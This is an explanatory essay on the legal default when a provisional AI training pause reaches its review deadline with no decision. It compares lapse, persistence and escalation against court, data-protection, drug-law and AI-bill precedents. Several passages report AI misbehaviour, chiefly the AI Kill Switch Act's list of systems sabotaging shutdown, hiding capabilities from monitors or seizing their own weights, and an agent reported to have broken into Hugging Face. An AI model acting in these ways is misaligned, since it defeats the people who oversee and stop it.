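# What happens to a provisional AI pause when its review deadline passes without a decision

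## What a provisional pause is, and what can follow a missed deadline

A provisional AI pause is a temporary order to stop an AI training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) or to take a finished model out of use. An authority issues it on preliminary evidence because a full review may finish too late to prevent the harm. The order sets a review deadline, by which a reviewing body must confirm the pause or lift it. If the body confirms the pause, it becomes a confirmed halt, which rests on a completed finding and has no near expiry date. If the body lifts it, the run resumes. If the deadline passes and the body has done neither, the legal result is called the default.

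### From warning sign to release

A provisional pause starts with a warning sign, and proposals differ on what should count as one. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers need a regulator's approval to train the most capable models, and its warning sign is a model that exceeds its forecast. Its example is a model that matches the state of the art a third of the way through training and looks likely to improve a good deal more. The regulator's board could then force a pause in training. It could also do so if the regulator would probably have denied approval based on the revised forecast. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book against building superintelligence, has a looser test, which is met when monitoring finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

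Evidence like this raises a suspicion without proving it. OpenAI had such evidence in August 2026, when it reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. It paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that development continued. OpenAI chose to pause that work, whereas a provisional pause is ordered by an outside authority, but that authority will often know roughly as much as OpenAI did.

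Some proposed pauses are not provisional. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025) presents a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a pause would follow a finding by AI safety institutes (bodies that assess the risks of AI) that the risks had become unacceptable. Such a pause is closer to a confirmed halt. The problem of a missed deadline arises only when the pause begins before the finding is made.

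During the review, the body collects test results and documents, hears from the developer, and votes. A model can be released in stages, as Anthropic's Fable 5 was when it returned after a U.S. government order in June 2026.

### How a review ends with no decision

The plainest case is a deadlock, in which the body votes but reaches neither the majority it needs to confirm the pause nor the majority it needs to lift it. This can happen only where both answers need a positive majority. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a 15-member Executive Council accepts an emergency change to the treaty's limits if a majority of those present and voting favour it, and rejects it otherwise, so a tie counts as a decision to reject. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a closely related draft, puts only the United States and China on the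 council at first and requires them to agree, so either can block a proposal alone.

More testing will not always resolve a split vote, because members who agree on every test result can still disagree about how much each danger matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts whose approval would be required to relax an AI agreement, and notes that governments and experts may weigh the dangers differently, with some most worried about mass unemployment and others about AI systems that escape control.

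A body may also be unable to vote because too few members attend. The 15-seat council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum, so six absences stop every vote. Five of the seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so if all five stayed away, one more absence would prevent the council from voting.

A review body can also miss its deadline when all its members are in place but they lack solid evidence to vote on. Perez explains that this is likely with AI because the developer usually knows a model's capabilities first and most fully, designs the tests, interprets the results and shapes what outsiders can examine. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the international agency refuse a planned run if it does not get enough access to the data, which at least gives developers a reason not to withhold it. But even complete evidence may not settle the matter. Finke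 describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability: the decision should depend on whether the danger has really fallen, which is hard to establish beyond dispute.

A reviewer can run out of time because drafters fix the number of days in advance, while the difficulty of the question varies from run to run. One way to avoid this is to stop the clock, which means suspending the deadline while the reviewer waits for documents or does more work. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency has 30 days to respond to a reported run and can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice. The agency therefore never has to miss a deadline, and the developer may never get a firm date for a decision. Governments may appeal "excessive delays" to the agency's director or its council.

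Some delay is deliberate. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would relax an agreement, and expects that others may spend resources to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed. On a panel, the same motives can lead a member to request one more test or skip the vote. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these tactics from bad luck, since an absent member may be ill or boycotting, and a missing file may be lost or hidden. The default takes effect whenever there is no decision, so it gives the same result in all these cases unless the drafters write exceptions.

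### The three defaults and their legal counterparts

Administrative law has long had to settle what happens when an authority does not answer in time, mostly on permit applications. A statute can treat the application as approved (deemed approval) or as refused (deemed refusal). Deemed refusal usually exists so that the applicant has something to appeal. The If Anyone Builds It draft uses deemed approval for medium-sized training runs. A government reports the planned run, and it is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, uses deemed refusal. A company's petition against a stop order fails if the Secretary of Homeland Security does not answer it within five days.

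Each of the three defaults for a provisional pause corresponds to a kind of deemed decision. Under *lapse*, an unconfirmed pause ends automatically, which amounts to a deemed approval of the run. Under *persistence*, the pause continues until someone lifts it, which amounts to a deemed refusal of a request to resume. Under *escalation*, the unreviewed pause becomes a confirmed halt, as though the panel had endorsed the regulator's preliminary finding, so it can be called a deemed confirmation. Article 79(8) of the EU AI Act has a roughly similar rule for AI systems on the European market. A national authority's provisional measure is deemed justified if neither the European Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months. That situation differs from a panel trying and failing to reach a decision, because the Commission and the other authorities had a chance to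 object and didn't use it.

The analogy with permits is weak at one point. Deemed approval normally applies to a request, and the applicant gets what it asked for if the authority doesn't act within a set time after filing. A provisional pause involves no application. The authority itself orders a run already under way to pause, and its later failure to decide affects that order.

A missed deadline has different stakes for an AI pause than for a permit application. If the pause lapses, a training run can resume even though someone has raised an alarm about it, whereas a permit granted because an agency missed its deadline usually covers an activity that has raised no alarm. If the pause continues, it holds up a developer who has already started and is paying for the hardware. An applicant whose permit is deemed refused has not yet started.

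The default set by "silence counts as a no" depends on the question the law asks. If the question is "Does the panel confirm the pause?", silence as a no leads to lapse, and silence as a yes leads to escalation. If the question is "May the run resume?", silence as a no leads to persistence, and silence as a yes leads to lapse. A drafter who borrows a formula from permit law without checking which question it answers can end up with the opposite of what they intended.

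### Day 31 in an invented case

Suppose an authority flags a training run on day 0 and stops it. A nine-member panel has 30 days, and it needs six votes either to confirm the pause or to lift it. On day 30 five members vote to confirm, three vote to lift, and one is absent. The developer's cluster, the block of specialised chips on which the run was going, sits idle at a cost of 5 million dollars a day, so the pause has cost 150 million dollars by the deadline. (A real developer might find other work for the chips, which would bring the figure down.)

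A vote like this one is an ordinary result of the six-vote rule. With all nine members voting, the panel fails to decide only if it splits five to four. With eight, three of the nine possible splits produce no decision, and with seven, four of the eight do. With six, only a unanimous vote decides anything, and with five the panel cannot decide at all, so the rule also acts as a quorum. The empty seat matters in this case because a ninth vote to confirm would have made six and settled the matter, while a ninth vote to lift would have made the count five to four and still produced no decision.

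| Default | Legal position on day 31 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The order ends and the developer may restart the run | A new order from the authority, if the law allows one on the same evidence |
| Persistence | The order stands and the review stays open | One more vote to confirm, or three more to lift |
| Escalation | The order becomes a confirmed halt and the review closes | A fresh proceeding, or an appeal against the halt |

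Under lapse, the cost stops at 150 million dollars, and the run restarts even though five of the eight members who voted wanted it to stay stopped. The condition in the table matters because if the authority can issue a second provisional pause on day 31 based on the same warning sign, it could keep renewing the pause every 30 days, and lapse would then work like persistence.

On day 31, persistence and escalation have the same immediate effect. The chips sit idle and another 5 million dollars is lost, which comes to about 1.8 billion over a year. The two differ in their legal consequences. Under persistence, nobody has yet found the run dangerous, and the panel still has the case. Under escalation, the danger is legally established, even though the vote fell one short of the number the panel's rules require. Escalation does give the developer a decision that is generally easier to challenge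 in court, because it is final. The money lost under either outcome has to be weighed against the harm to expect if the warning sign was real and the run goes ahead.

### No international body, and no text on the question

As far as the published record shows, no international body has the power to order such a pause as of December 2026. In the fullest count, dated 4 October 2026, Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. Those seven are from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. The international texts in the survey, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the OECD's AI principles, contain no such requirement. The closest thing to an exception is regional. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power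 covers models on the European market, not training runs.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development on demand as something the world still has to build. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. Their catalogue of about 400 open research questions has a heading for a short-term pause.

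No published text seems to focus on the missed deadline. Finke comes near it in a discussion of treaties, noting that the mechanism for weakening or ending an AI agreement "has received little attention", and finds that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the timing of a mutual pause and puts the last supportable review date for a proposed 36-month pause at about month 19. That estimate concerns when to hold a review, not what happens if the reviewers do not decide. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore (NUS) criticises a pause proposal from Anthropic for having no exit criteria, and calls a pause without them "merely a deferral".

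The closest thing to a direct answer is one sentence in Perez, which recommends that emergency stop orders "expire after a short statutory period unless renewed". The other sources are bills, treaty drafts and the older law of administrative deadlines, and they don't share a single rule. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, emergency changes to the treaty's limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them, and planned runs go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. An order to pause a run already under way has no deadline and lasts until the agency deems the run safe.

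## The view that a pause should lapse unless it is confirmed

An authority may stop a training run before anyone has proved a danger because proof may come too late. That reason weakens with time. By the review deadline, the authority has had weeks to run tests, read the developer's documents and hear its response. If it still can't persuade the reviewing body, lack of time no longer justifies the order. On this view, the order should then end unless the authority can justify it on the evidence it has by that date.

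Another argument for lapse is that it makes the pause's supporters work to confirm it. In the hypothetical nine-member panel, the five members who voted to confirm the pause were one vote short. If the pause continues by default, they have what they want on day 31 without doing anything more. If it lapses, they need a sixth vote before the deadline, so they have a reason to track down the absent member, press for the missing test, or draft a narrower order that one of their opponents could accept.

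A time limit may also make governments more willing to act early. An official who suspects a danger can stop a training run for a month knowing that a mistaken order will expire, but would need much more confidence to issue an order with no end date. Legislators may grant the power more readily for the same reason. Both effects are still guesses, because no authority has a record of using such orders on training runs.

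The closest precedent is the U.S. order of June 2026 against two released models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators complain that the Commerce Department cited a national security concern without disclosing it. The department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone within hours. Eighteen days of private negotiation followed. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at Cravath, more than 100 approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions four days later, except for some on Mythos outside the United States. An expiry date of a month or more would not have shortened this episode, but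 it could have obliged the government to give its reasons to a reviewer by a known date or lose the order.

### Fourteen days in a U.S. court

American courts have long had an order of this type, the temporary restraining order. Under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side. Suppose a company learns on Monday that a former engineer will sell its trade secrets on Tuesday. The company files a sworn statement of specific facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the engineer can respond. Its lawyer certifies any efforts he made to notify the engineer and why the judge should not require notice. If the judge agrees, she signs an order that describes the injury, explains why it is irreparable, and records the date and hour it was issued.

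The judge also sets the order to expire within 14 days. Before then, she may extend it by up to another 14 days if she finds good cause and records her reasons. Extending it beyond 28 days normally requires the engineer's consent. Meanwhile, the court must hear the company's request for a preliminary injunction, a longer order that can last until trial, as early as possible and ahead of almost all its other business. If the company doesn't pursue that request at the hearing, the judge must dissolve the temporary order. The engineer can also ask the judge to lift the temporary order before the hearing, on two days' notice.

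The U.S. Supreme Court enforced these limits twice in 1974. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters*, employers obtained a restraining order against a strike in May 1970, and a trial court held the union in contempt when it struck again that November. The Supreme Court found that the order had expired long before, because such orders should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer". In *Sampson v. Murray*, it held that a court that extends a restraining order past the limit has in effect issued a preliminary injunction, which must meet a stricter test and can be appealed. A judge therefore cannot make a two-week order last indefinitely by taking no action.

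For an AI pause, the most useful feature of the rule is that it lets the restraint end even though a court can impose it only where the threatened injury is irreparable. On day 15, if nobody has acted, the order no longer stops the engineer from selling the secrets, and no court can make them secret again. American law accepts that risk because the order was issued after hearing only one side. The injury in such a case usually falls on one company, though, and a court can roughly estimate it in money, whereas a regulator who fears that a model will help someone build a weapon is worried about people who are not parties to the case.

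Two further differences matter for anyone copying the rule. First, a single judge decides, so there can be no deadlock, and an order usually expires because the applicant failed to make its case or the judge chose not to extend it. Second, Rule 65(c) requires the applicant to post security, money from which the other side can recover if the restraint proves wrongful, but it exempts the federal government. A developer stopped by a U.S. agency under a similar rule would have no such security to claim on, so the expiry date would be its main protection against a long and mistaken order.

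### Three months under European data law

Under Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, one authority issues an urgent order and a different body confirms it. Normally the data protection authority of the country where a company has its European headquarters leads any case against it, and the other national authorities must work through that one. In exceptional circumstances another national authority may act at once, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. It must promptly send the measure and its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit. If it thinks a final measure is urgently needed, it can ask the Board for a binding decision, which the Board should adopt within two weeks. The national measure lapses unless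 a final one replaces it.

Article 66 also lowers the voting threshold for urgent cases. The Board normally needs two-thirds of its members for a binding decision in a dispute, but a simple majority is enough for an urgent one. Under that rule, the panel in the invented case would have confirmed the pause, because five of its nine members voted for it. A drafter who worries that pauses will lapse for lack of confirmation can keep the lapse default and make confirmation easier.

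Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used the procedure against Meta in 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and has its European headquarters in Ireland, selects advertisements by tracking what people do on its services. On 14 July the Norwegian authority banned this behavioural advertising in Norway where Meta's legal basis was a contract with the user or its own legitimate interests. The ban ran from 4 August to 3 November, and Meta faced a penalty of up to one million kroner for each day it failed to comply. Meta asked the Oslo District Court for an injunction against the ban and lost in September.

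Later that month the Norwegian authority asked the Board for a binding decision. The Board has two weeks to decide, but time spent completing the file does not count. It decided on 27 October, seven days before the Norwegian ban was due to expire. It told the Irish authority to ban the same processing throughout the European Economic Area within two weeks, with effect one week after the Irish authority notified Meta. The Norwegian ban could therefore expire on 3 November, up to two weeks before the European ban took effect. A lapse rule can avoid such a gap by keeping a confirmed pause in force until its replacement takes effect.

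Supporters of lapse hope for this pattern, in which one authority acts fast, a wider body examines the case, and confirmation arrives in time. But Norway had good evidence. Ten days before its order, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a German case against Meta and taken a strict view of those same legal bases. Nobody disputed that the tracking took place, and the open question was largely legal. By contrast, a panel reviewing a training run would have to predict what an unfinished model can do.

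A ban has also run out under the same procedure. In May 2021 the Hamburg authority barred Facebook's Irish company from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes, again for three months. In July the Board found that Hamburg had not shown the infringement or the urgency needed for a final measure, and asked the Irish authority to investigate instead. The Hamburg order expired in August without a separate act to lift it, though in this case the Board had reached a decision.

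### A lapse rule written for AI

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies much the same scheme to AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with four cosponsors, and it was still pending in mid-September, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a survey of AI bills by the Florida public broadcaster WLRN. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or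 an escape from the developer's control.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment exists, whereas a final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The Secretary must normally first give the company notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent to allow time for them.

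The deadlines interlock in a way that makes silence costly for the Secretary. Suppose the company receives a provisional order on day 0.

- The company has until day 10 to apply for an expedited hearing. If it does not apply, the Secretary may issue a final order at any time from then until day 45.
- If it applies on day 10, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by day 40, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
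- Once the Secretary decides, the provisional order has seven days left, but it can never run past day 45. After a decision on day 40, the Secretary therefore has five days in which to issue a final order.
- If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the order lapses. No final order can follow, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force and only after any hearing application has an answer.

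The bill also bars the Secretary from issuing a new provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. This would prevent what the invented case allows, where an authority could renew an unconfirmed pause every 30 days on the same warning sign. At the invented cost of 5 million dollars a day, an unconfirmed order under the bill would cost the developer at most 225 million dollars.

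A final order also lapses after 90 days, though the Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill therefore never produces a confirmed halt in the strict sense, because every order under it has an early expiry date.

In one case under this scheme, an order continues despite a missed deadline. A company under an order may ask the Secretary to rescind it, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, but the bill sets no consequence for a late answer. While the company waits for a reply, the order stays in force until its expiry date.

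The bill provides less independent review than Article 66. The official who stops the run also decides whether to confirm the stop, and can appoint the officer who conducts the hearing. An expiry date pushes this official to act but does not bring in a second opinion. Because one official decides, a lapse would come from neglect, doubt or a lack of evidence rather than deadlock.

### Clocks on release

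Most other review deadlines in AI law apply to the release of a finished model. They are easy to confuse with the deadline on a training pause because the review periods are similar in length. Under nearly all of these release deadlines, the developer may go ahead if the government doesn't decide in time. But a release review, like most permit procedures, usually begins before anyone has warned of a danger, and the reviewer has a finished model to test.

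Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets the weakest of these time limits. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, rather than before public release. The order adds that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Under the framework, therefore, neither a formal objection within the 30 days nor silence at the end of them blocks anything. The government has other powers, as Anthropic found ten days after the signing.

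The length of the review period was disputed until shortly before the signing. Gold and Holmes, in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported for CNN in May that one version allowed up to 90 days, while some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump put off the signing because he thought the order "could've been a blocker". The final text allows 30 days, and Slaughter and May's interview attributes the cut to industry concerns. If developers bargain this hard over a review period they are free to ignore, they will probably fight harder over one that decides whether their run restarts. Under a lapse rule, a shorter review period makes the pause more likely to end unconfirmed.

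Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The law firm King & Spalding's commentary, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, contrasts this duty with the voluntary framework in the executive order. But the bill requires no approval, and the security guidance that the NSA would share after testing is voluntary, so a developer that has given access on time can release the model on day 22 even if it has heard nothing. A developer that broke the access rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market without the NSA's guidance, so a slow agency could increase the fine.

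The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) is a Senate bill that Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It would have let a developer release a model if the government missed the deadline for its first review, but kept a ban in place if the government missed the deadline for reconsidering it. A new office in the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to examine a model before release, starting when it accepted the developer's notice, so a delay in accepting the notice would have postponed the whole review. The bill forbade release only if the head of the office had prohibited the model, so a developer could have released it on day 91 if the review was unfinished. Once the office had prohibited a model as dangerous, the developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day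 limit. Nothing in the bill would have lifted the ban if that limit passed without an answer.

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions, such as software that ranks job applicants, sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. The test can run for six months, with one possible extension of six more, and the authority can suspend it if something goes wrong. Because the test is temporary and can be stopped, wrongly failing to answer does less harm here than it would if it led to a model's permanent release.

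| Text | What the clock governs | Length | Result if the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | A stop on development, release or internal use | 45 days | The stop ends |
| Executive Order 14409 | Sharing a model with trusted partners | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The developer shares it as planned |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | Release of a model | 21 days | The release goes ahead |
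| S. 5616, first review | Release of a model | 90 days | The release can go ahead |
| S. 5616, second review or appeal | An existing ban on release | 90 days | The ban stays |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | A field test of a high-risk system | 30 days | The test counts as approved, where national law allows |

Of the clocks in this table, only the FRONTIER Act's applies to a training run that an authority has already stopped. A lapse also only returns the developer to its position before the order. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), a draft statute from an American advocacy group, combines emergency powers with permits that depend on independent private audits. Under such a system, a developer whose emergency order had lapsed would still need its permit, so legislators could let emergency orders expire without automatically allowing every unconfirmed run to continue.

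### When nobody decides and nobody can appeal

A lapse is hard to challenge because it changes the legal position without anyone giving reasons. The U.S. telephone company Verizon benefited from this in 2006. It had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop applying certain rules to its broadband services for businesses. By statute, such a petition counts as granted if the FCC does not deny it within a year, which the agency can extend by 90 days. The four commissioners in office split two to two, the extended deadline passed in March 2006, and the rules stopped applying to those services.

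In *Sprint Nextel v. FCC* (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case brought by Verizon's competitors. It reasoned that Congress had granted the petition through the statute and the FCC had done nothing, so there was no agency order to review. The same problem could arise when an AI pause lapses. If the panel splits and the run restarts, a neighbouring government that wanted the pause to continue would have no decision to challenge and no reasons to rebut. The FRONTIER Act has a similar effect. With one exception, it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order has followed, so an order that lapses will usually never reach a judge.

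Congress has since shown that drafters can fix this problem. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) split two to two over the results of an auction that set prices for power capacity in New England, so the prices took effect automatically. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), the same appeals court again found nothing to review. The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 changed the rule for electricity rates. If FERC misses its deadline because of a two-to-two split or the lack of a quorum, its inaction now counts as an order accepting the new rate. Each commissioner must put a written explanation on the record, and opponents can ask for a rehearing and then go to court.

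The repair has already worked once. In 2021 FERC split evenly on a new pricing rule from PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, and the rule took effect. Opponents sued, and in December 2023 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reviewed the deadlock under the ordinary standards and left the rule in place. A drafter could add the same clause to a lapse rule for AI, so that an unconfirmed pause ends with a reviewable order and a signed statement from every panel member. This would improve accountability more than safety, because the PJM judgment came more than two years after the rule took effect, and a training run that restarts on day 31 can finish in months. A court would need the power to restore the pause within days to protect anyone in the meantime.

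### Renewal without end

A lapse rule may also fail to end a pause, because the holder of the power can keep renewing it. In February 2018 the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration placed all fentanyl-related substances, chemical relatives of a powerful opioid, under the strictest category of drug control, including substances that nobody had tested. It used an emergency power that lasts two years, with a possible third while permanent proceedings are under way. As the two years ended, Congress extended the ban by statute to May 2021 and ordered a study of it. More extensions followed, several of them inside spending laws, until the HALT Fentanyl Act made the ban permanent in July 2025. By then the temporary ban had lasted more than seven years, and the government had never examined the class substance by substance.

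Defenders of lapse can answer that each extension required a vote in both chambers, which gave opponents a regular occasion to object and made Congress face the question again. Under persistence, the 2018 order would have continued without anyone in Congress having to defend it. This benefit is real but smaller in practice than in theory, because Congress mostly responded to the deadlines by extending the order. A legislature can also override an expiry date it has set for an agency.

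The protection a renewal requirement offers depends on how hard it is to renew an order. The FRONTIER Act makes a second provisional order difficult to issue by requiring different facts, but the Secretary, acting alone, could renew a final order every 90 days by making a new finding. Keeping a final order in place for as long as the fentanyl order lasted would take about thirty such findings. Each would have to rest on current facts, and the Secretary would have to publish it, subject to redactions, and send it to Congress within three days.

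## The view that a pause should last until it is lifted

The usual causes of a missed deadline, such as a split vote or a late file, have little to do with how dangerous the model is. The warning sign that led the authority to stop the run on day 0 is still unresolved on day 31. On this view, the order should stay in force until someone with the power to lift it has looked at the evidence and lifted it.

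A missed deadline can be some evidence of whether a run is dangerous, because reviewers may miss deadlines more often with dangerous runs than with harmless ones, or the reverse. Suppose that one in five runs that trigger a pause is dangerous. If the panel fails to decide equally often on dangerous and harmless runs, the chance that an undecided run is dangerous stays at 20%. If clear dangers are easy to confirm, the panel might leave only 30% of dangerous runs undecided but 50% of harmless ones, and the chance falls to 13%. If developers of dangerous runs are better at delaying a review, those rates might be reversed, and the chance rises to 29%. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. Even at the lowest, about one undecided run in eight is dangerous, and if the pause lapses, all the undecided runs may restart.

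A mistaken pause is also easier to undo than a mistaken restart. A developer that stops a run can save the half-trained model and continue later from the same point, so a mistaken pause wastes time and money and may lose the developer its lead over competitors. Once a restarted run finishes, a thief can copy the model's weights. Aaron Scher and three colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments have to stop development before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards they must control its use as well as its training.

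AI models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the test used an unreleased OpenAI model.

In the invented case, another 30 days of pause costs the developer $150 million. If the restarted run could cause $1 billion of damage, and the extra month would let the panel catch the danger, the wait is worth the cost when the chance of that damage is above 15%. For $100 billion of damage, the threshold is 0.15%. But this calculation gives the same answer every month, so it can justify a pause that never ends. The extra month is worth something only if somebody uses it to find out more.

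### Silence in drug and chemicals law

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both defaults in the same procedure. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application, and the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. The FDA can order a clinical hold, which delays a new trial or suspends one already under way, if the trial exposes patients to an unreasonable and significant risk or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. It can give the order by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days.

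To end the hold, the company answers the FDA's concerns in full and asks for permission to resume. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing with reasons. Under the regulation, even if the FDA misses that deadline, the company may not resume until the FDA tells it that the hold is over.

The agency therefore treats 30 days of silence as permission when nobody has raised a concern and as refusal once it has identified one. A provisional pause on a training run resembles the hold in that it also begins with a warning, but it may be harder to end. A drug company can often satisfy the FDA by lowering a dose or supplying missing data, while a developer whose half-trained model behaves strangely may not know what to change.

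In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to file safety evidence before selling a new drug. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically on the 60th day unless the government refused it or postponed the date, to at most 180 days after filing. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence weak but could not prove that the drug was harmful. When a 60-day period was about to run out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and its next submission started a new period. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

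Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had only a few cases, mostly from tablets Merrell had given to doctors for trials. In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs. Since then, each new drug has needed the FDA's explicit approval, and it stays off the market if the decision is late.

Supporters of persistence can fairly cite this history, but the automatic rule never let thalidomide through. Kelsey kept it out for 18 months by restarting the clock. That depended on her noticing each date and resisting the company's pressure, and Congress had good reason not to rely on one reviewer again. However, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half, though other researchers have attributed part of the decline to other causes.

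Congress made the same change for industrial chemicals in 2016. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Since June 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture can start. If it misses the deadline, which it can extend to 180 days, it must still make that finding, and it must refund the review fee unless the company caused the delay.

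The EPA has missed most of these deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished fewer than one review in ten within 90 days. In May 2025 the agency counted more than 500 new chemicals whose reviews had overrun the legal limit and announced that it would move staff to work on them. A rule that took effect in January 2025 calls for more detail from manufacturers at the start, which may save time later. Neither measure restored the old default. A fee refund in the tens of thousands of dollars has evidently not been enough to make the EPA punctual, and a drafter who makes an AI pause last until it is lifted should expect similar delays unless the reviewer faces a larger penalty for lateness.

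### The AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act lets an unconfirmed order lapse. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in the same month, keeps an order in force when the government fails to answer a challenge to it. In the text that its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, submitted to the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security may act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

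- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it or by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

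The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not have to hear from the company first. The order can require the company to cut off users or shut the system down. A company that defies the order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on day 0. The company has until noon on day 2 to petition for reconsideration, and the system stays off in the meantime. The Secretary must decide within five days of the petition, so by day 7 at the latest. If the Secretary does not answer, the petition fails and the company gets no explanation. The company has until day 60 to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order.

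Those 60 days run from the order, and the bill does not require a company to petition before suing. The deemed refusal therefore adds little to the company's rights, since the company could have sued on day 1. It does give the company a date after which it can stop waiting, and it prevents the Secretary from delaying a court case by leaving the petition unanswered.

The bill does not specify what happens after day 60. Suppose the company's engineers fix the fault on day 90. The order has no expiry date, the deadline for a petition passed on day 2, and the Secretary has no duty to look at the new evidence. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the bill sets no test for doing so. A drafter could solve this by copying the rule on clinical holds, which lets a company ask for release whenever it has a full answer to the agency's concerns.

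The bill does not cover training runs. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. For that reason, Broadband Breakfast questions whether it would cover the Hugging Face breach, even though Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach. The bill also requires a finding that an incident has already happened, which gives the government a stronger justification for an open-ended order than a warning sign would.

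The official record of the U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### The Fable 5 order had no deadline

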